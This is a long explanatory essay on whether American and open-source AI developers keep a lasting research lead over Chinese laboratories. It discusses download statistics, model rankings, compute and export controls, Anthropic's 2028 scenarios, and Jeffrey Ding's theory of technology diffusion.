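# Do Western and open-source AI developers hold a lasting research lead over China?

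## What is being compared, and how the question changed after 2023

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and further training turns them into chatbots, coding assistants and similar tools. A few dozen companies and institutes, most of them in the United States and China, build the important ones. A common view in 2023 was that American and European companies made the discoveries, a worldwide community of programmers who shared their work freely improved on them, and Chinese companies adopted the results some months later. If that was right, the Western position looked safe, because Chinese companies depended on others to make the advances first.

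Chinese companies now publish most of the best models that anyone can download, so the "open-source community" no longer belongs on the Western side of the comparison. The strongest models the public can use, however, still come from American companies. People who cite one of these facts to dispute the other are often talking about different kinds of lead.

### Three meanings of a lead

In the plainest sense, a country leads in capability if its developers have the most capable model in existence. The handful of most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. A lead is usually expressed as a lag, the time between the first model to reach some level of ability and the first from the other side to match it. In February 2026, Nathan Lambert estimated in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best downloadable models, by then Chinese, were about six months behind the best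 American ones. Lambert was building open models himself at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, so he had reason to want the lag to be smaller.

A lead in ideas is different from a lead in model performance. A company can invent a training method that everyone adopts and still have a weaker model because it owns fewer chips, and the company with the best model may have invented little of what went into it. In *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Ngor Luong credits Chinese laboratories with advances in design and training that are now standard across the industry, and also places the top American models a step ahead on the main tests.

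Another comparison is who will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and the one Luong takes from the commission's 2024 report is stricter, requiring a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Chinese policy documents use a term that translates as "general AI", which Luong interprets as broadly capable AI used in factories, research and services, with no claim to rival human thought. If that interpretation is right, the two governments have different goals, and the question of who gets there first has no single answer.

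What would make a lead durable depends on which of these is meant. A lead in capability can shrink, hold steady or grow. Lambert notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more money and computing power than the makers of open models, so many people expected the gap to widen, but it had not. He thought open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. Such a lag is durable in that nobody catches up, but a customer who waits half a year can get nearly the same thing from another developer. Money may determine whether the gap widens or narrows. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert treats the long run as more a question of economics than of ability.

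A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026, when he judged a new Chinese model to be fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now". The gap in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate at which the best models improve. If the best models gain 10 points a year on some scale, a rival six months behind trails by 5 points. If progress then speeds up to 30 points a year and the rival cuts its lag to four months, the gap grows to 10 points. Both sides can then cite accurate figures, one showing a shorter lag and the other a wider gap in ability.

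Ideas are different because publication makes them available to everyone, so no single published discovery can support a lasting lead. To stay ahead in ideas, a country's researchers would have to continue to make most of the important discoveries, or keep them secret long enough to benefit from them.

For AGI, whether a lead lasts depends on what happens after the first system exists. If that system greatly speeds up research on its successor, rivals might not be able to close a six-month gap before it matters. If it is just another very good product, a six-month lead gives its developer only a sales advantage.

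### The developers, and what "open" means

"Western" in this debate mostly means American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini, doing much of the research at Google DeepMind in London. Meta, Nvidia and the Allen Institute have put more of their effort into models that others can download. Europe's main entrant is Mistral, in Paris. In China, Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek makes models under its own name, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, makes GLM. MiniMax is a smaller company in Shanghai, and the large internet companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also build their own models.

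These companies differ in how freely they share their models' weights, or parameters, the very large set of numbers produced by training that determines how a model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's own service or an approved partner's. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, then run and adapt the model.

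Open source is a stronger claim than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the weights, the code and information about the training data. InfoQ (2024), a news site for programmers, reported that developers need not release all the data if they describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any developers do even this. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Exceptions outside that list include a Swiss public consortium, which released its model's weights, data and training code. But when people say that China leads in "open-source AI", they nearly always mean open weights. Outsiders can study and modify an open-weight model but can't repeat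 the work that produced it, which is a limitation when the subject is research.

Licences also complicate the comparison, and those from Chinese companies are often more permissive. DeepSeek lets anyone host and resell its models. Mistral's licence for Medium 3.5 includes an exception based on revenue, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Meta's newest open-weight model has a similar condition. Any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

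The divide between open and closed models only roughly matches the divide between China and America, though many charts make the two look the same. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, while Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of that year.

### How open models moved from the West to China

The United States led in open models at the end of 2022. Its share of downloads from Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their models, was then over 60 percent, according to a study reported by the AI news site The Decoder. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which followed about 1,500 open language models, found that the first releases from Mistral, a European company, dominated the months after November 2023, before Meta's Llama 3 took over in 2024. Mistral's models and earlier versions of Llama had been the common starting points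 for most of 2023.

For about two years, open-source AI was mostly Western. Lambert recalls that researchers in both America and China ran their experiments on Llama, and Luong notes that many Chinese developers were adapting open Western models. With Chinese teams building on Meta's work, it was easy to see China as an adopter.

The open models of the time were also weak. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, combined four tests into one score. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model, scored 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024, with the largest version of Llama 3.1. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which came within a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of score. Lambert and Brand also date the change of leadership to that month. They used votes from Arena, a site where people compare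 two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and found that V3 ranked above the best American open model.

Few people outside the field noticed until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it appeared about four months after OpenAI announced the first such model. DeepSeek let anyone download it. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek's app briefly became the most popular on Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares lost almost a fifth of their value within days. Other Chinese companies then moved from closed models to open ones. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and MiniMax also switched to open models, according to Hugging Face (2026).

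R1 tends to get the credit for the whole shift, which is a little unfair to Alibaba. Developers had begun moving to Qwen some months before, after version 2.5 came out in September 2024. By the time Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, the momentum was on the Chinese side. Kimi and GLM models followed that summer. Lambert and Brand's counts of total downloads since November 2023, sorted by the home region of the developer, show how fast things moved:

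| Region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States at the end of July 2025. The trend was even steeper in derivative models, the adapted versions that other developers make and post. Chinese models were the basis for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026, while Europe's share fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent. Luong counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone by the end of 2025. Hugging Face counted 113,000 in March 2026, and Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

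Download counts are a crude measure, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once may then run it for a million customers. The Chinese total also depends heavily on Alibaba's Qwen family, which accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads. Without Qwen, China would have around 200 million, far fewer than the United States. Still, the shift toward Chinese models is broader than one company. It also appears, without depending on Qwen, in figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Among the most used open models there, the Chinese share of text processed rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months, and in January 2026 DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for the largest parts of that share.

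These numbers show whose models other people choose to build on, but they don't directly measure capability or invention. They still matter for research because academics' discoveries fit best with the model they use by default, which Lambert says is now Qwen.

Meta, which had led the push for open models, meanwhile moved away from them. Llama 4 disappointed, and Yann LeCun, until recently the company's most senior AI scientist, later said that its test results had been "fudged a little bit". In April 2026 Meta released a successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race* (Buntz, 2026) quotes an executive at another laboratory who called this a huge deviation from Meta's earlier strategy.

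Meta did not turn entirely to closed models. It released a small open-weight model in August and Muse Spark Open on 15 October, which its head of AI described as the most capable American open-weight model so far. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days earlier, and that it compared these, rather than Muse Spark Open, with the best of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta now shares some good models and keeps others closed, roughly as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

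The rankings of 1 September 2026, which Mozilla reproduces, show the result. The four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. The strongest open models were overwhelmingly Chinese. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 were among the leaders, and Mistral ranked some way below them. The 2023 claim grouped Western companies and open developers together, but by 2026 a large part of the open community, including Western members, was building on Chinese models.

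### Assigning a discovery to a country

All these counts assume that a model has a nationality, which can be assigned in more than one way. If a researcher who grew up and studied in Beijing makes a discovery while working for Google in London, the discovery is Chinese by her origin, American by her employer and British by her place of work.

Lambert and Brand assign each model to a country or region by the headquarters of the organisation that released it. They call this an imperfect proxy because it ignores who the contributors are. Deciding where an organisation is headquartered can also take judgement. Their list puts AI21 Labs, a company from Tel Aviv, under the United States, and Hugging Face, which has French founders and offices in New York and Paris, under Europe. Luong counts a model for a country if at least one organisation based there helped make it, but leaves out 101 models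 that American and Chinese organisations made together. About half of all downloads on the Hugging Face site are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country.

It is also common for a model to combine American and Chinese work. One popular model on the site is a version of Llama, from the American company Meta, that China's DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. Whether a tally counts such adaptations as new models can change the result entirely. Luong, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, found 337 Chinese open models and 622 American ones by the end of 2025. In July 2025, China's State Council had claimed 1,509 for China and said the country was ahead.

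Whether to classify researchers by employer, place of work or origin depends on the kind of lead being measured. The employer matters most for capability, because the company owns the model and its home government can restrict or requisition the model. Place of work may be a better measure for ideas, because researchers learn from the people around them and take that knowledge with them when they move. Origin gives some indication of the future supply of talent. It is also the measure most favourable to China, since many researchers who took their first degrees there now work for American laboratories. Their papers are evidence of American strength today, and of later Chinese strength if they return to China.

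## The case that the Western lead will last

People who expect the Western lead to last usually argue from how discoveries happen, and current rankings play only a supporting part. In its strongest form, the argument has six steps:

1. A few Western laboratories had most of the ideas behind today's models.
2. Finding more ideas of that kind takes large experiments, which need computing power (often shortened to compute), money and many talented researchers in one place. The leading Western laboratories have far more compute and money than their Chinese rivals.
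3. A follower can reproduce a discovery once someone else has made it, but this doesn't give the follower the ability to make the next one.
4. The follower therefore stays behind, by at least the time that copying takes.
5. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and they help most where the systems are best and compute is most plentiful.
6. The follower therefore falls further behind.

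A reader can accept the first four steps and reject the rest. The lag would then stay steady, as Lambert expected for open models. It would grow only if AI sped up research more for the leaders than for everyone else.

### The 2023 version

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) made an early form of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. It responded to technology executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies and help China. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that China was too far behind for this to be a serious worry. Chinese AI researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

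They attribute much of this to Chinese teams' dependence on research from abroad, which the teams mostly reproduced and adjusted. In their account, the best-known Chinese models also did not live up to their publicity. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0 in 2021 with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, it showed only recorded examples. They also expected censorship, regulation and dependence on foreign chips to hold Chinese developers back.

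The estimate of the gap went out of date fastest. It may have been right in mid-2023, but it was no longer right 18 months later, when DeepSeek released V3.

Censorship turned out to matter less than the authors expected. They thought developers would struggle to block forbidden topics and still answer most questions well. One Chinese chief executive had joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Chinese models still avoid such topics, but programmers abroad use them heavily, and anyone with the weights can train the restrictions away. Three years later, Ding noted in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in his newsletter ChinAI, that Perplexity, an American AI search company, had offered its users a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the censorship. Regulation doesn't seem to have been much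 of an obstacle either, given how many models Chinese developers have released since.

The point about chips has held up best. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that the US bars from sale to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

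The cyclist comparison is harder to judge. It came with a prediction that China's research would probably slow if research elsewhere did, but research elsewhere has not slowed, so this is untested. The broader conclusion, that China was not about to surge ahead, has held so far.

In 2023, people often saw the American lead as a reason for calm. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum post on US policy, argues, like the essay, that the US was far enough ahead to adopt safety rules even if they slowed innovation. By 2026, some of the people who most wanted to preserve the lead were describing it as fragile.

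### Hassabis on catching up and inventing

By January 2026 it was hard to argue that China was years behind, and the case for a lasting Western lead had shifted to invention. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on a CNBC podcast that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind", closer than expected a year or two earlier. Gülen (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, also reports that Hassabis doubted whether Chinese laboratories could "innovate something new beyond the frontier".

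DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis saw no Chinese breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the design that Google researchers invented and that most language models now use. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he blamed "mindset" more than technological constraints, while crediting China with world-class technical talent. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) quoted him as seeing no "new silver bullet technologies" in DeepSeek's work.

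In a podcast interview from around April 2026, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis credited Google and DeepMind with about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He said researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, or it may fail in the main system, so a laboratory with many ideas needs a lot of compute just for experiments. He thought the three or four leading laboratories were starting to pull away, partly because their coding and maths tools help them build the next generation of models. He also said existing ideas were yielding less, which would favour laboratories that could find new ones. He estimated that the open-source community takes about six months to work out and rebuild what the leaders have done.

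He was comparing laboratories, not countries, and those falling behind would include Western companies. The 90 percent figure is also an impression, and it creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If Google and DeepMind had nearly all the important ideas, OpenAI and Anthropic had very few, yet both have produced some of the world's best models.

An employee of a Chinese AI laboratory tells part of that story in *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Huxiu essay on DeepMind's past. DeepMind had its early successes with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Hassabis thought less of language models. OpenAI bet instead on the transformer, which Google had invented, and overtook Google with it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to rush out a rival, and it later merged its two main AI groups. OpenAI did have some of Google's talent as well as its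 published ideas, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had worked at Google. The employee also admits that much of the work at Chinese laboratories imitates DeepMind or pays tribute to it, which supports Hassabis on where the ideas came from.

Hassabis had an interest in making this argument because he ran the laboratory he was praising, and Google benefits if people believe that whoever made the last breakthroughs will make the next ones. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026.

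### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's version of the case, published on 14 May 2026, rests on compute. The company accepts that Chinese laboratories have innovative, world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says they lack chips and the money to buy them. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements in method, which let it get more from the same chips. As models take on more of the research, they also help to build their successors. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore becomes an advantage in methods and then a durable lead in AI.

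If that is right, Chinese models should be further behind than they are. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to two workarounds. Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or use them in foreign data centres, and they rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In the first scenario, the US government closes off both. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. All the leading laboratories are in the United States, and when one releases a much better model, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies find customers only in a small group of autocracies. American organisations use AI to strengthen their networks against Chinese hackers. All this attracts allies and researchers, which extends the lead, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing in talks on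 AI and trade.

In the second scenario, the workarounds remain and Washington relaxes its controls on chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing quickly uses them in industry, the armed forces and state security, and its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones, and offer models that are second-best but cheap. These data centres use older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips meet part of the demand at home.

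The first outcome depends on three sets of policies:

- The US would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on the equipment that makes chips. Anthropic wants more money for enforcement.
- It would also have to deter distillation, for example with a law that makes clear it is illegal to extract a model's capabilities through fraudulent accounts, and by helping laboratories share information about such attempts.
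- The government would promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers don't get established abroad. This would affect market share more than the capability of the models.

In Anthropic's full description of the second scenario, Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones, although Anthropic introduces the scenario by saying China might even overtake America. Anthropic also estimates that America led by several months or more in May 2026. On capability alone, the bad outcome therefore looks much like the present, and the proposed policies would lengthen a lead that America keeps in both scenarios.

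The policies and the help from AI would together have to lengthen the lead quickly. Suppose Chinese models were six months behind in mid-2026 and are 18 months behind in mid-2028. Over those two years, the Chinese laboratories would make only as much progress as the American ones make in 12 months. China's relative speed would have to fall by half almost at once. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at its range of 12 to 24 months or how much each policy would contribute.

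The effect of AI on research is also uncertain. *DeepMind CEO示警* (莊, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese financial news site, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's production code by May 2026, up from under 10 percent before February 2025. That is a big change in how its engineers work, but the share of code doesn't measure the speed of research. Chinese companies are also trying to automate AI development. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, made AI that trains itself one of the company's four main goals.

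Anthropic would benefit commercially if Washington took its advice, because its Chinese competitors would lose access to chips and to Claude's answers. In February it had accused three of them of distilling Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the timing was also good for lobbying, since President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls. A month later, however, the Commerce Department used such controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's own models, Mythos and Fable, until early July.

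According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology leaders, investors and foundations also promoted the idea of a race in Washington, and many people there came to think that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

Ding, who in 2023 had thought Americans overestimated China, compared Anthropic's reasoning to religious dogma. He pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, export controls look less attractive, because China has time to build its own advanced chips. Ding also observed that many people who could criticise the paper well, including former Biden administration officials, now work for Anthropic or hope to. A reader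 replied that Ding had hardly considered that AI might improve itself, which is the argument's reason for expecting the lead to grow.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. On that timetable, the United States would only have to keep its lead until 2028 or 2029 to reach AGI first, while on Ding's it would have to keep it through at least ten years of Chinese investment in chips.

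### Too little invention or too little compute

Hassabis and Anthropic both expect Western laboratories to stay ahead, but for different reasons. Hassabis questioned whether Chinese laboratories can originate major ideas, though he did not claim to have shown that they can't. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories can invent but have too little compute to lead. Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, was closer to Anthropic's view. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, citing the difference in computing infrastructure.

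Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* lists several handicaps for Chinese developers that make each other worse. A shortage of chips slows each round of trial and improvement, and heavy use of distillation limits how good a model can become. Engineers focus on test scores at the expense of practical use, and large consumer companies want products sooner than open-ended research can supply them. American companies learn from the failures that serious users around the world encounter. Developers of open-weight models probably get less of this information, because people can run a downloaded model on their own machines without sending anything back.

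The lack of a Chinese invention comparable to the transformer doesn't settle which version is right. If new ideas need testing at scale, as Hassabis says, a laboratory without enough chips would make few major discoveries whatever its mindset. Better evidence would come from Chinese laboratories that had plenty of compute for several years and still found nothing important. The strong version, taken literally, is already difficult to defend because the whole industry has adopted some Chinese methods. Its defenders have to argue that these methods are refinements and that the discoveries that matter are larger.

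The two versions also have different implications for export controls. If Chinese laboratories can't do original research, selling them more chips would help them copy faster but wouldn't let them lead. The controls would then matter less than Anthropic thinks. If a shortage of compute holds them back, the controls matter a great deal. The weak version is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to expect a permanent lead, because Chinese companies could catch up if they obtained enough chips or found methods that needed fewer of them.

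## The case that the lead is closing, and the case that use matters more than invention

Some analysts think the Western lead is already too short to rely on. Others argue that who uses AI matters more than who invents it, because the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy benefits most. Either argument could be right without the other, though commentators often treat them as one. China could catch up with American laboratories but use AI poorly, or it could stay six months behind permanently and still gain more from AI than any other country.

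### Why a short lead may be fragile

The view that the lead is closing won many supporters in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. In Arena's votes on front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see), K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the general text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* treated this as the end of America's "commanding lead". As recently as April, the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In September, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

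People who think the lead is closing expect Chinese laboratories to keep catching up because research ideas are hard to contain. Companies publish papers, employees change jobs, and once one laboratory has shown that a method works, its rivals know it is worth trying. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained its first reasoning model, yet DeepSeek soon had a reasoning model of its own, R1. Papers may matter less now that American companies share less of their best research, as Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a House committee in April. But China has plenty of people who can work out unpublished methods. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the United States ahead in every field of AI except human resources, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* (2026).

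A shortage of chips can also push a laboratory toward better methods. Chan gave the committee several examples. Chinese developers rely heavily on the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that models read and write. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, that needs less computation. In the original design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's version focuses on the tokens that look relevant, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot built a different version that can handle texts of up to a million tokens with much less memory. It also designed one of its Kimi K2 models to run with weights stored in four bits each, which takes a quarter of the memory they would need at 16 bits.

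American laboratories look for savings like these too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. The savings may not close the gap, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods and American laboratories can adopt them. If a method lets everyone do twice as much with the same chips, a laboratory with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. Chinese teams might have a more lasting advantage if they have become better than their richer rivals at finding such savings.

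Chinese developers benefit from publishing their models, because outsiders find faults in an open-weight model, adapt it to new tasks and write software that runs it more cheaply. The developer can use whatever they share, but outsiders don't share a lot of this work. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further to make Composer 2, a proprietary model that Moonshot can't download. Information about how people use the models often stays abroad too. Peter Walker (2026), OpenRouter's head of insights, calculates in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that companies headquartered in the United States serve 44 percent of the tokens on Chinese-built models on OpenRouter.

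The best Chinese models may not stay open. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included not releasing them publicly, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). If Beijing chose that, Chinese developers would lose much of their outside help, and their models would reach fewer foreign customers.

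### Keeping pace and overtaking

Most of this evidence supports the claim that China will keep pace, with its best models staying within several months of America's. The claim that China will overtake America needs more evidence. A Chinese laboratory would have to release the world's most capable model, then do it again after its American rivals had responded. Kimi K3 did not meet the first condition, as Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

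Some of the reaction in July also compared things that don't match. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set K3's scores on general tests beside Dario Amodei's estimate, made ten weeks earlier, that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. General test scores are weak evidence about those capabilities.

Mozilla found that the gap between open and closed models resets with every round of releases, so the American lead could stay short but stable. But if an accident or a strict new law stopped American laboratories for half a year, they could lose first place, which would not happen with a two-year lead.

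People inside the Chinese industry have been more cautious than the headlines suggest. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* covers a January 2026 conference in Beijing where Lin Junyang gave his odds of less than 20 percent. Tang Jie warned there that the gap might be widening despite the success of recent Chinese releases. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief scientist for AI at Tencent, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years. He saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. All three spoke six months before K3, so they might be more optimistic now, but K3 did not ease the chip shortage.

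Money is another obstacle to China overtaking the United States. Chan told the House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute described China as a fast follower, a country that quickly reproduces what others invent. He said it wants to overtake the United States by 2030 but lacks the capital, talent and chips to do so. The Lowy Institute's comparison is hard to reconcile with his claim about talent, but not with his other claims.

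Jensen Huang has seemed to support both claims at different times. In November 2025, Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that China "is going to win the AI race". Nvidia then posted a statement from him saying China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'*. In October 2026, Huang still warned of very serious competition but said that American laboratories, computing systems and infrastructure led the world, according to JawaPos' *Huang Peringatkan AS agar Tak Remehkan Tiongkok dalam Persaingan AI dan Cip* (2026).

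Huang had a commercial reason to talk up the competition. He wanted Washington to relax its limits on chip exports, and argued that the limits only helped China advance its own technology. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000.

### How a technology changes the balance of power

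All of this assumes that the country with the best laboratories will gain the most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who co-wrote the 2023 essay on China's supposed AI prowess, disputes that in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks many scholars of international relations misread the history of industrial revolutions when they argued that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting most of the profits before others can enter it.

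His theory begins with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every part of an economy can use. As he explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, a technology has its effect only when it reaches the people who could use it, and for electricity that meant nearly everyone. The companies that make the technology are a small part of the economy, and most of the gain comes later, when factories, farms and offices reorganise their work around it, which can take decades. A country that reorganises faster than its rivals has higher productivity growth over a long period, and its economic power grows.

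A hypothetical example shows why the spread of a technology can matter more than its invention. Suppose one country dominates a new industry that makes up 3 percent of its economy, and the technology makes that industry 50 percent more productive. The whole economy gains about 1.5 percent. Another country, which invented nothing, imports the technology and uses it to raise productivity by 10 percent in industries that make up 80 percent of its economy. Its economy gains about 8 percent.

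Ding argues that how fast a technology spreads depends mostly on education and training. A few inventors can produce a breakthrough, but thousands of ordinary companies can't use it without engineers and technicians who know how to adapt it. The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary from Ding's university, gives Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution as one of the book's cases. Ding puts more weight on iron machinery, which spread gradually through many trades, and on the many British mechanics who could build, install and repair it, than on the cotton mills and great inventors of the familiar story. France had better advanced technical schools, but Britain had more people with the practical skills that the new machines required.

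In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding concludes that the leading countries were those that adopted general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

Ding thinks this favors the United States, even though China has a huge manufacturing sector and a government that pushes companies to adopt AI. According to ChinaTalk, his 2023 paper found that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume. He told The Wire China that the United States is better at it. He was still calling China a fast follower in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), recorded a month before R1 was released. So he thinks the United States was ahead in both invention and use, and that its politicians worry too much about invention.

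The 2023 paper came before Chinese companies began to publish the best open models, so its finding might be out of date. But anyone who uses Ding's theory to predict that China will win has to show that Chinese businesses, including small ones far from Beijing and Shanghai, now adopt AI faster than American ones, and download counts from an international website don't show this.

American companies now use similar reasoning to lobby for open models. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that US leadership will depend less on any single frontier model than on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. Microsoft would benefit from such a policy because it sells cloud computing to companies in all those sectors.

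### What Beijing wants from AI

Chan's testimony is the clearest statement of the view that China has different goals for AI. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers don't aim for AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services, and the national AI Plus programme promotes these uses. They are especially interested in machines that act in the physical world, where China can draw on its factories and its suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it had built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Xiaomi and the carmaker NIO are trying humanoid robots on assembly lines.

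Many of these examples are plans, trials or production figures, and they don't yet show that AI has made the Chinese economy more productive. Chan also reports that the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars, that American laboratories make some of the best software for robots, and that American businesses are spreading AI through their own economy. He expects China's advantage to be in mass-producing the machines.

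Chan attributes Beijing's preference for practical uses both to government priorities and to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage is the main reason, China's aims could change once it eases.

Some signs of change have already appeared. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. Z.ai's plan to build AI that trains itself is another sign, since developers usually want such a system in order to reach much more capable ones. The Commerce Ministry's talks on restricting exports of the best models suggest that some officials now regard them as strategic assets, because an ordinary industrial tool would not need that kind of protection. But the ministry may only have been worried about misuse. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system, and gave Claude and GPT as examples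 of models that could help people find and exploit security flaws.

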